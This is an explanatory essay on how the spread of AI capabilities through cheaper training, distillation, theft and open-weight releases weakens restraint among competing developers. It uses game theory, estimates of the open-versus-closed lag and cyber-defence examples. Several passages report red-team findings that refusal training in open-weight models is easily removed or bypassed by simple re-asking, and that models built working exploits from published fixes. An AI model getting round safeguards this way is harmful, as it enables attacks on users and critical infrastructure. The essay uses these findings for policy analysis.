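# How the Spread of Powerful AI Capabilities Can Undermine Restraint Among Competing Developers

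## The claim and the background it needs

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually limit what they build or release. They train a model to refuse some requests, reserve its strongest version for a few customers, or delay training the next one. Each limit loses the company money or time, so a company that accepts the loss while its rivals do not may fall behind. AI governance researchers have worried for years that once many developers can build the same system, one may release it without limits, and the rest may then see little point in keeping theirs.

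In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies raised this worry themselves. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) described executives and researchers who believed they could not safely slow the race on their own and wanted governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. Three days later, over a span of nine hours, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

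### The argument in four premises

Written out in steps, the worry has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Once developers know that a capability is possible, it comes within reach of many of them.
2. When many developers are able to release it, at least one will do so without limits.
3. That release weakens the reasons the others have for their own limits.
4. Developers respond to those reasons.

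Therefore many developers abandon restraint, including some who would have preferred that everyone keep it.

A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, regardless of who built the system. Restraint is any limit a developer sets on itself that requires it to give something up.

Diffusion here means the spread of the ability to build or run an AI system from its first developer to others. Economists often use the word for the uptake of a technology by its users. A second company that trains a model as good as the first company's is an example of diffusion in the sense used here. A hospital that subscribes to a chatbot is not, because it has adopted AI without gaining the ability to build or run a model of its own. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, use the word in much this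 way. They argue that as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, reaching a given level of performance takes less money, so more actors can afford it. The same trend lets the biggest spenders go further on their existing budgets. The premise that capabilities spread therefore requires only that others later reach the level the leaders have already passed, even if the leaders stay ahead indefinitely.

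Capabilities can spread through cheaper training, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) also lists theft and the open publication of models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a national security specialist, says many in the industry believe that if a technology can be invented, somebody will sooner or later invent it. Martin calls this attitude, which lies behind all of these developments, "collective fatalism".

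The premise about release concerns the developers as a group rather than any particular one. It holds even if all but one are cautious, whatever that one's reason for releasing. That developer may want customers or prestige, believe in openness, or think the danger is small.

One developer's release can weaken another's reasons for restraint, because much of the case for withholding a capability is that doing so stops attackers from getting it, or at least delays them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that the security value of a restriction depends on how long it delays each kind of user, how useful the capability would have been to them, and how many defenders get access in the meantime. If a rival has already published something equivalent, the delay shrinks. Paying customers who dislike the first company's limits can also switch to the rival.

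Developers' reasons for restraint can weaken without changing what they do, so the argument needs a separate premise about how developers respond. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) gives the usual support for this premise, which is that executives fear losing the lead if they show restraint. But companies might also respond to a rival's good example. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes an opposing "Race to the Top", in which one company's careful practices attract talent and customers until other companies copy them.

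The last clause of the conclusion makes the argument more than a complaint about careless companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes how this could happen. One company cuts its safety testing to release sooner and improves its position, so the others cut theirs to keep up. They end up in roughly the same positions relative to one another as before, but all of them invest less in safety than they would have liked.

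### Who the developers are, and how they release models

A frontier developer is a company or state project whose models are among the most capable, or close to it. In late 2026 the group is small. Martin names four American companies at the top: Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google, and Elon Musk's xAI. On 29 September these four signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord commits them to layers of safety controls and audits, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that it sets no penalties and does not address how fast anyone develops AI. The accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

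China has its own developers, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Amodei estimates, in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), that American companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six months to a year.

The argument depends as much on how a developer releases a model as on who the developer is. A model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, the numbers it acquires in training. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), this lets the developer watch how people use the model, limit how much they use it, cut off an abusive customer, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model.

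An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The developer loses control over each downloaded copy. Whoever holds a copy can retrain it for another purpose, remove its safety features and pass it on, without the developer's help or knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) calls open-weight releases irreversible in this sense. A developer that regrets an open-weight release can't quickly tighten it, as it could with a closed release, and can only decline to publish the next model.

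People still have good reasons to publish weights. A hospital or a government office can run an open-weight model privately on its own machines. Researchers can audit it, speakers of languages that large companies neglect can adapt it, and everyone depends less on a handful of suppliers. The best open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's running survey, *Open-weight models*.

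Several arrangements fall between the two kinds of release. A developer can give selected users access to a model first, or publish weights with built-in safeguards, though a skilled user may be able to remove those safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for tiers of this sort, in which the developer publishes a model's weights only once it can do so safely. One company can also use both kinds of release. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025 but kept its most capable model closed.

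### The forms restraint takes

The mildest form of restraint is a safeguard, a measure that makes a model harder to misuse or less likely to cause harm. Martin mentions an Anthropic report on users who tried to get Claude's help with research that could aid in building biological weapons. A filter that blocks such requests is a safeguard, but it has a drawback for the developer because it also blocks some requests from legitimate biologists.

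Restricted access goes further, with the developer letting only certain people use the model, or nobody outside the company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some staff at both companies think models the companies have already built are too dangerous to release. A company that agreed and kept such a model in-house would give up the revenue from a product it had already paid to develop.

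A delay postpones a step that the developer still intends to take. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, said the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how closely the model's behaviour matches what people intend. Six weeks is a large part of a lead of a few months.

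In a pause, a developer stops some activity entirely for a time. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, describes a very short and narrow pause that Anthropic is trying out. For 14 days after the company finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days, but considers a general pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

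Amodei wants pacing, which means holding speed down so that safety work can keep up. The opposite is racing, or developing at full speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a mathematical model of two rival firms, each of which chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing) at every moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed in between. Two firms that are level with each other and with safety knowledge can pace by moving at that speed.

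### Payoffs, dominant choices and equilibrium

Researchers study when rivals would keep or drop such limits using a few ideas from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how good each outcome is for each player.

Suppose two bakeries, A and B, share the same customers, and each must decide whether to open on Sundays. All amounts are in hundreds of euros a week. If both stay closed, each earns 5. Opening costs 2 in extra wages. If only one opens, it takes 3 in trade from the other, so it earns 5 + 3 − 2 = 6 and the other earns 5 − 3 = 2. If both open, neither takes trade from the other but both pay the extra wages, so each earns 5 − 2 = 3. Each pair in the table gives A's payoff first, then B's.

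| | B stays closed | B opens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays closed** | 5, 5 | 2, 6 |
| **A opens** | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |

If B stays closed, A earns 6 by opening and 5 by staying closed. If B opens, A earns 3 by opening and 2 by staying closed. Opening is A's dominant choice because it is better for A whatever B does. The same holds for B, so both open and earn 3, although each would earn 5 if both stayed closed.

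That outcome is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its own choice while the other's stays the same. Fudenberg and Koh apply the same test to their two firms. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. A baker who closes alone on Sundays drops from 3 to 2, and would do better only if the neighbour closed too.

An equilibrium also doesn't require a dominant choice. If a bakery opening alone earned 4 instead of 6, each baker would do best by copying the other. There would then be two equilibria, one with both bakeries closed and one with both open, and each baker's choice would depend on what they expected the other to do. Game theorists call the original table a prisoner's dilemma and the altered one a stag hunt. Martin thinks the AI companies see themselves in something like a prisoner's dilemma.

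### Misjudgement, the prize and the shared risk

Unlike the bakers, AI developers may not fully understand their situation and may harm third parties through their choices. Discussions of the AI race also often treat three different causes of haste as one.

One way restraint can fail is through error, even without rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of agents who all care only about the common good, any one of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on a private judgement of whether the step is wise, someone will take it more often than is best, because only one of them needs to be too optimistic. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. In the table's terms, the agents all want the same payoffs, but one of them has misjudged them.

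Competition for a prize affects even developers who have interpreted the numbers correctly. In Gan's model, each lab divides its computing power between research and other uses, and labs that reach a very advanced level of AI sooner have better odds of winning a commercial prize. Part of a lab's gain from moving faster comes from taking the prize from someone else. Gan calls this incentive the contest. A lab would have it even if it alone bore all the danger its research created.

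The remaining cause is that no lab bears all of that danger. In Gan's model, a catastrophe that starts at any one lab destroys what every lab has at stake. A lab that speeds up keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only its own share of the added risk, which is a third if there are three equal labs. Gan calls the part it ignores the hazard externality. This externality would remain even if there were no prize to win, because each lab would still want its revenue sooner. Gan counts only the labs' losses, so including the losses of everyone outside the industry would increase the share of the danger that each lab ignores.

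Of these causes, misjudgement can explain why somebody releases a dangerous capability even when everyone means well. The prize and the risk that falls on others also help explain the release, but they matter more for what the other developers do next.

These causes also call for different remedies. If developers pooled their safety estimates, an over-optimistic one might reconsider, but a lab that knew the danger and expected to profit anyway would have no new reason to stop. For risk that falls on others, Grey and Segerie point to the drug industry, where companies compete hard but seldom race to the bottom on safety, because approval rules and liability make safety failures expensive for the company that causes them. Similar rules would make an AI developer take into account more of the harm it might do, but would not reduce the reward for arriving first.

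## How a capability spreads from its first developer to many

The argument's first premise is that many developers can obtain a capability once they know it is possible. A second developer can rebuild the capability, helped by the knowledge that someone has done it, by published methods, by cheaper training or by the outputs of the first developer's model. It can also steal the finished model, or download the weights if the first developer publishes them. How quickly other developers can do this limits how long one developer's restraint can keep a capability scarce.

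### Knowing that it can be done

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies revealed that such weaknesses could be found, but they restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the US National Security Agency briefed its British counterparts at the National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid.

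Even an announcement with this little detail helps a rival. A team that doesn't know whether a flaw exists has to weigh the effort of searching against the chance that there is nothing to find. Anthropic and OpenAI removed that doubt. They also narrowed the search by saying that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods based on different mathematics and designed to withstand quantum computers. A rival can infer that the weaknesses are in older methods still in use, and that the best current models can find them.

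The companies could hardly have kept quiet, though, because the owners of vulnerable systems need a reason to replace them. A public warning gives them one, but it also reaches attackers. The NSA had referred to the discoveries on 2 December, when it told operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, responded to those who wanted to slow research that could produce dangerous mathematical results. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) wrote that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country's borders or a handful of AI laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser wanted researchers to keep looking for dangerous results but to be careful about how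 they disclose them.

The December findings give this view some support, since two companies reached them separately within months of each other. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Google also told the NSA about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics, though to a lesser extent. But all three companies are at the frontier and have enormous computing budgets, so their similar timing is weak evidence of how soon a smaller laboratory would get there.

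### Published methods

When a developer publishes its methods, others don't have to find them on their own. Anthropic did this in July with *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described two attacks that its researchers found with a model called Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to survive quantum computers. The other is a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publication put nobody at immediate risk. The December findings concern algorithms that people rely on now, and Anthropic withheld the methods.

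Methods for building models also spread, but less freely than they once did. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. They think advances now pass between companies mainly when employees change jobs, and otherwise through leaks or independent discovery.

### Cheaper training

A developer that learns nothing from its rivals can still wait for training to get cheaper. Pilz and colleagues describe how money turns into performance in two steps. A developer invests a sum *i*, which buys a number of computing operations *b*. Training with those operations produces a model with performance *p*, a direct measure such as how accurately the model predicts text. If *h* stands for the price performance of hardware and *a* for the efficiency of the training algorithms, then

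*b* = *h*(*i*) and *p* = *a*(*b*), so *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)).

Cheaper chips improve *h*, and better training methods improve *a*. Either way, the same investment yields a better model than it did before.

As a given level of performance gets cheaper, more developers can reach it, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Every developer, including the leader, can also get better performance from the same budget, which they call the performance effect.

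Suppose a company spends $100 million training a model, and the cost of matching that model falls to a sixth each year. After two years, a rival can match it for about $2.8 million ($100 million ÷ 36). If the first company then spends another $100 million, it gets as much training as $3.6 billion would have bought at the start.

| Years since the first model | Cost of matching it | What $100 million now buys, at the original prices |
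|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $16.7 million | $600 million |
| 2 | $2.8 million | $3.6 billion |
| 3 | $0.5 million | $21.6 billion |

At this rate, a company with $10 million to spend can match the original model after about 15 months, and a research group with $500,000 can match it after about three years. Both still trail the leading developer, which has built better models by then.

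The sixfold rate is an assumption, and the rival's wait depends heavily on it. Pilz and colleagues cite older estimates in which the price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computation needed for one image-recognition test every nine months. Together these would cut the cost nearly thirteenfold in two years, so the rival would pay about $8 million instead of $2.8 million. Even in that earlier period, the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

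In the simple version of the model, each developer's budget stays constant and everyone gets the same improvements. In reality, the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and kept some of their advances secret, which widens their lead. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million. But the lead can shrink if performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader has almost no room to improve and everyone else can catch up.

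The model implies that the biggest spenders will usually reach dangerous capabilities first and that others will follow as costs fall. This gives the first developer some time to test a capability, warn people and prepare defences before others have it. It may not use that time, because developers don't always notice everything their models can do before the public gets access. The biggest spenders also won't always be first, because a specialised biological model may need little computation. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much as GPT-3.

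Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. That works only where defence is feasible. In biology, even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had helped to design.

### Copying a rival's outputs, and theft

The calculation above also assumes that every developer trains its own model without help from anybody else's. A developer can instead use distillation, which means sending many prompts to a stronger model and training its own model, usually a smaller one, on the answers. The new model gains much of the stronger one's ability at a lower cost.

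OpenAI and Anthropic have accused several Chinese start-ups of covertly distilling their models. The two companies and Google now use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft, to share information on how to prevent this, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. The accusations come from competitors and do not establish how much of the Chinese models' ability came from distillation. A developer can block this route completely by keeping a model in-house, since nobody outside can then send it prompts.

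A model kept in-house can still be stolen. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or major terrorist groups could break into a leading developer's systems and copy the weights of its most capable models. They would then have the models without paying to train them. Research findings may be easier to steal than models, because a mathematical method can fit in a short document, while the weights of a frontier model fill a very large file.

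VandeHei reported that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the cryptographic work, and that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause. Whichever account is right, the fear of theft shows a limit of restricting access as a form of restraint. Even if a company restricts access to a dangerous model, others could steal it, a risk that doesn't arise while the company delays building it.

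### Publishing the weights

A dangerous capability spreads fastest when a developer publishes the model's weights, which it may do for reasons unrelated to that capability. Everyone with suitable hardware then has the capability at once, including developers who could never have paid for the training.

Since the developer no longer controls the copies, the only safeguards left are those built into the model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who have the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

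GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, had similarly weak protection. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. They acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help defenders.

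Nobody can recall copies of published weights, so everything that open-weight models can already do would remain available even if every developer stopped publishing new ones. Running a model with a given level of capability also requires less powerful hardware over time. Epoch AI, a research group, found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

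### How long the lag is

Researchers measure how fast a capability spreads by the lag between its first appearance and its arrival in another class of models, usually open-weight ones. AISI's July 2026 study tested skills useful for cyberattacks, giving models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require more than ten years' experience in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model at the time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

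AISI also tested the models in simulated computer networks, where they had to carry out a whole attack on their own. One simulation has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer simulations, and the networks had no active defenders.

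The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far into the network than a Claude model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was new.

Other researchers use broader measures. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a separate Epoch index for cyber skills. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length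 of the tasks that models can complete.

The most recent general estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took an open-weight model's score on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

| Estimate | Open-weight models compared | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
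| AISI, 2025 | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best available since January 2023 | General | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models generally | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
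| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Ergo (Amazon) | General | 177 days |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag vary partly because researchers tested different skills. Epoch found a longer lag for cyber skills than for general ability, and an even longer one, about seven months, on a test of whether models can interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

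The estimated lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI recalculates its scores many times from resampled data to account for uncertainty, and it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if that model beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher than the closed model's, the estimated lag would rise from four months to six.

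The measured lag also depends on the date of the estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, and then drops. An estimate made just after a big open-weight release will therefore show a shorter lag than one made just before.

Most of these figures probably understate the true lag. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. Leading companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, such as those that found the cryptographic weaknesses, so a capability may exist for months before the measured lag begins. Comparisons across years have a further problem because, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier,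 Kan and colleagues, 2026), every benchmark is a product of its era. On an old test that the best models have nearly mastered, a follower will look close behind even if it struggles with newer and harder work.

A past lag is still not a good forecast of the next one. In July, AISI warned that its result did not show whether open-weight models would match the large jump in cyber skills that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. Open-weight models have since matched much of that jump. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the Moonshot model, whose weights came out in November, matches a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while openly available models have become more skilled.

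The lag between the first developer and its followers could easily have been longer or shorter. It depends on how fast the leaders increase their spending, how well they guard their methods, whether followers can train on their outputs, and whether any developer near the frontier publishes its weights. A company can change its policy on publishing weights in a day.

### What defenders can do with the time

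During the lag, defenders can use the strongest closed models while attackers must use weaker ones or get past safeguards. Anthropic planned for this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. The company gave trusted defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing instead of selling the model to everyone. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before GLM-5.3 arrived with comparable skills, according to Fasano and colleagues.

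Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until the fix is installed on their machines. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before it ships them to users, and Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested what an attacker could do in between. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to identify the flaws and built working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks could have read files and stolen passwords from a user who only opened a web page. Like the cryptography announcement, a published fix reveals that a flaw exists, but it gives attackers far more information about where to look.

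Some repairs take longer than open-weight models typically need to catch up with the leading ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. Even on this faster schedule, two of the best-equipped companies in the world may need about as long as an open-weight model needs to catch up. Hospitals and water companies are likely to be slower. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had issued their own warning in June. Uren (2026),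 in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took the June warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought anyone could confine these capabilities to well-meaning users.

According to Axios, the companies behind the August letter expected a wave of hacking threats against hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure, as AI makes sophisticated skills cheaper and easier for attackers to get. New kinds of attack would be hard to prepare for in a few months. But if these skills mainly make familiar attacks cheaper, ordinary defences will still help the organisations that have them. AISI noted in July that the NCSC has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and to use AI in their own defences.

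## Why the least cautious developer decides for everyone

When several developers have the same capability, any one of them can publish it, and the others can't undo that. The capability stays scarce only while all of them hold back, so the developer with the most favorable view of releasing it decides for everyone, even if that view is wrong.

### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues use this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, because it took only one well-meaning person's misjudgment to cause the damage.

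In their model, *n* agents each estimate the value of a step. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error, and an agent acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose the step is in fact harmful, and each agent has a probability *p* of mistaking it for a good one. If the errors are independent, all *n* agents hold back with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the probability that at least one acts is

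*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 5%, the probability is about 23% with five developers and about 64% with twenty, even though the developers in the larger group are no more reckless than those in the smaller one. Their average estimate may be close to the truth, but the highest estimate decides what happens, and it tends to rise with the number of people estimating. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

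The danger also grows over time. If five developers face three such decisions, each about a different capability, the chance of at least one mistaken release is 54%.

Real developers vary in how cautious they are. Suppose four of them each have a 1% chance of releasing something harmful and a fifth has a 50% chance. The probability of at least one harmful release is then 52%, and it would still be 50% if the four careful developers reduced their risk to zero.

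The chance of a mistake also depends on how bad the step is. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, *p* is about 16%, and with four agents the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about half. At a true value of −3, the chance is below 3% even with twenty agents. This is somewhat reassuring about obvious disasters, but less so about rare ones. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that estimates of rare disasters rest more on theory than on data, so different people reach very different answers and the curse gets worse.

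Developers may also make the same mistakes, since they read the same research and hire from the same pool. If they always judged alike, a release would be no more likely with twenty developers than with one. The middle column below shows the case where they all share a single judgement half the time and judge independently otherwise.

| Developers (*p* = 5%) | Always independent | Shared half the time | Always shared |
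|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 35% | 5% |

Developers who share the same judgement are less likely to make a mistake alone, but if that judgement is wrong, none of them will object. Their agreement is also weaker evidence that they are right. According to a comment under the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, if most people take their opinion from the same guru, the majority view amounts to little more than the guru's opinion.

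### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone who could act alone for the common good should become just enough less willing to do so to offset the unilateralist's curse.

Sharing evidence is the obvious first step, but evidence about a dangerous capability may itself be dangerous to share, and developers may not know who else has the capability. Even well-informed people often still disagree.

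A developer that can't consult anyone can still correct its own estimate. Its decision to release matters only if everyone else has held back, so it should ask how good the release is likely to be, given that all the others judged it less favorably. In one version of the model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, a lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

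Agents can also leave the decision to the group, regardless of their own views. Under a majority vote, the middle estimate decides the outcome instead of the highest. Choosing one member to decide by a trait unrelated to optimism, such as height, would also help. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for the work.

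Someone must decide who votes on releasing a capability. If only developers able to release it take part, the vote is biased towards release, because those who thought the capability too dangerous to build are absent. Leaving the decision to national law doesn't work either when the effects cross borders, because the country most in favour of release then decides for all the others.

### When conformity does harm

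Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most people with access to the papers presumably opposed publishing them, so an imagined vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include outsiders, such as the American public. An earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also raises the awkward case of Galileo, who by the same reasoning should perhaps have obeyed the Church. It adds that conformity can strengthen already powerful groups by helping them act together.

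*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this further, arguing that people who break with their group already face social pressure, lost promotions, lawsuits and sometimes prison, so a principle of conformity would slow progress even more. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might have done net harm in the past. They suggest that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures, and also that the curse may once have offset too much deference. Whether a field should adopt the principle therefore depends on whether it now has too much independence or too little.

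Armstrong suggests a practical test for whether the unilateralist's curse matters, which is whether a later check exists. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because years of trials will catch the problem. Rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies lack such a check. Armstrong thought that future AI, though not the AI of 2016, would belong to all three categories.

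Governments have since added some checks, but unevenly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but apparently does not cover open ones. This gap matters because mistakes are hardest to undo with open models.

### Why developers publish without limits

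Developers also have reasons of their own to publish, which apply even when they judge the danger correctly.

One reason developers release model weights is money. Meta published its Llama models partly because businesses want models they control, and it acknowledges that wide adoption also benefits Meta, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* A company can also sell access to a model whose weights it gives away, as Moonshot does.

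Governments have strategic reasons to encourage developers to publish their models. The United States and China both had policies supporting open models in July 2026, and Xi Jinping has backed open weights while stressing human control of AI. A developer that publishes may therefore be following national policy.

Some developers believe that openness makes everyone safer, while others doubt that publishing adds much danger. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and Z.ai, leaves out the risk that people lose control of AI because it finds no substantial evidence that open release makes that risk worse. It also argues that the largest open-weight models take so much hardware and skill to run and retrain that the danger of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. These arguments may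 be right, but a developer that is wrong can't take back a model it has published.

No common standard requires developers to test such beliefs before acting on them. *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can publish a model with minimal evaluation even if another would consider it too dangerous to release openly. In 2025 Meta published the weights of its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

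### The case for open weights, and the replies

Withholding a model delays some people more than others. A state or a rich criminal group may steal it, copy it or find a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used software often can't. A restriction meant to stop attackers may therefore delay defenders longer than it delays attackers.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* puts this into a formula. If a group finds a substitute for the withheld model at a constant rate *λ* per year, the probability that it still lacks one after *t* years is *e*^(−*λt*). If the model is worth *q* to the group, releasing it at the start adds *q* × *e*^(−*λt*) on average to what the group can do after *t* years.

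The paper's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, release has added 0.39*q* for the sophisticated attackers and 0.50*q* for the defenders, so the defenders gain more. They would gain less than these attackers if defenders were the faster group, or if the attackers could make much better use of the model. Unskilled attackers, who have no substitute, gain the full *q*.

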